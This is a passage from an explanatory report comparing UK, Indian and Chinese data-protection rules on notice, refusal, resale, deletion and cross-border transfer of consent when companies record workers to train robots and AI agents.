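Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In October 2023 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers that is much like the EDPB's. Employers should usually avoid relying on consent, choose the least intrusive method, and remember that people expect more privacy at home. The ICO lists keystroke monitoring among the practices that call for an impact assessment. It also tells employers to consult workers or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to, but British employees have no equivalent of the German veto.

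Britain has since introduced a right to complain directly to the organisation that holds the data, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026), but changes in February 2026 also made it easier for companies to use automated decisions. Neither change settles whether an employer may train an agent on recordings of its staff.

### India's exception for employers

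India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in August 2023. The government published rules in November 2025 that give companies until May 2027 to comply with most of it. Egolab filmed tailors near Delhi more than a year before that deadline, so India's Data Protection Board can't penalise it under the act for failing to ask for their consent. Older rules from 2011 require consent for biometric and medical data but probably don't cover ordinary video of somebody sewing.

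From May 2027, companies will generally need consent that is free, specific and informed. They will have to explain what data they want and why, and offer the explanation in English or any of 22 Indian languages. The company would then have to give Shoba Kirubakaran, the apron packer in Karur, the explanation she got from a reporter.

The act lets an employer use data without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect itself from loss, such as a leak of trade secrets. Workers whose employer can use this exception may also lose the right to be given notice and the rights to see and erase their data, because the act ties these mostly to consent.

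A factory might argue that wearing a camera is part of the job. That argument looks weak when the video goes to a robot developer, because the factory can employ tailors without selling footage of them. A data firm such as Egolab doesn't even employ the tailors. An Indian company that records its own clerks to train its own office agent would have a better argument, but the courts will have to decide how far the exception goes.

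The act will also affect some existing footage. If people agreed to a recording before May 2027, the company must send them a proper notice as soon as it reasonably can, and they can then withdraw their consent. This would help the Bengaluru market vendors who never heard about Instawork's deletion process.

Under India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, employers must give 21 days' notice of new techniques that are likely to lead to layoffs. This could apply when a factory installs sewing robots, but probably not when it gives workers cameras to record their work.

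### Consent and state support in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has no general legal basis like legitimate interests. An employer can process data without consent if it needs the data to manage staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. Labour law requires the employer to discuss such rules with employees and consult their union or representatives, but China allows no unions outside the official federation, which the Communist Party leads.

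Recording a sewing line for a robot developer is unlikely to count as staff management, so a factory would normally need the workers' consent. It would also have to tell them who will receive the footage and why, and get their separate consent to share it. The garment workers 易 describes didn't know where their video went. If anyone can identify them from it, the arrangement probably breaks the law, even though nearly all of them agreed to wear the camera.

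Sensitive data under Chinese law includes biometric, medical and financial details, records of a person's movements, and all data about children under 14. A company needs a specific purpose, a real need and separate consent to use any of it. Someone filming chores for Mifeng could easily capture a child's face, which would require a parent's consent. Truly anonymous data falls outside the law, so companies have a strong reason to blur faces and remove sound.

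China's government wants more of this data. In March 2025, the premier's annual report to the legislature named embodied AI for the first time as an industry to develop. The same year, a humanoid robot centre backed by national and local government opened a training site in Shanghai where people steer robots to collect data. In a December 2022 policy, the government encouraged trade in data by separating the rights to hold it, process it and sell products made from it, so a company can sell data products without anyone deciding who owns the original data.

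State support and strict consent rules can coexist, for example at government-backed sites, where trained operators know what they are recording and their footage contains few bystanders. The two conflict more in factories and homes, where strict enforcement would slow an industry that the government promotes.

### How the rules compare

The table leaves out many exceptions, and the Indian column describes the rules from May 2027.

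| | EU and UK | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Company must explain the purpose and who receives the data | Company must explain the purpose when it asks for consent, but not under the employment exception | Company must explain the purpose and name any company that receives the data |
| Refusal | Workers can refuse consent, or object if the company relies on legitimate interests | Workers can refuse or withdraw consent, but can't opt out of the employment exception | Workers can refuse or withdraw consent, but can't opt out of necessary staff management |
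| Resale | Seller needs a legal basis and a purpose compatible with the original one | Seller generally needs consent that covers the sale | Seller generally needs separate consent, unless the data is anonymous |
| Deletion | People can often demand it, and regulators can order it | People can demand it if they gave consent | People can demand it after withdrawing consent or once the purpose is complete |

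Footage can also leave the country whose law protects the people in it. India lets companies send personal data to any country the government hasn't restricted, and its data protection act covers processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. The act may therefore not cover a developer in California that trains a robot on video of Indian tailors and sells nothing in India. In China, an exporter that relies on people's consent must get separate consent for the export. Larger exporters also need an official security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract. A European seller must usually bind the foreign buyer by contract to protect the data, unless the European Commission has approved the protection in the buyer's country.
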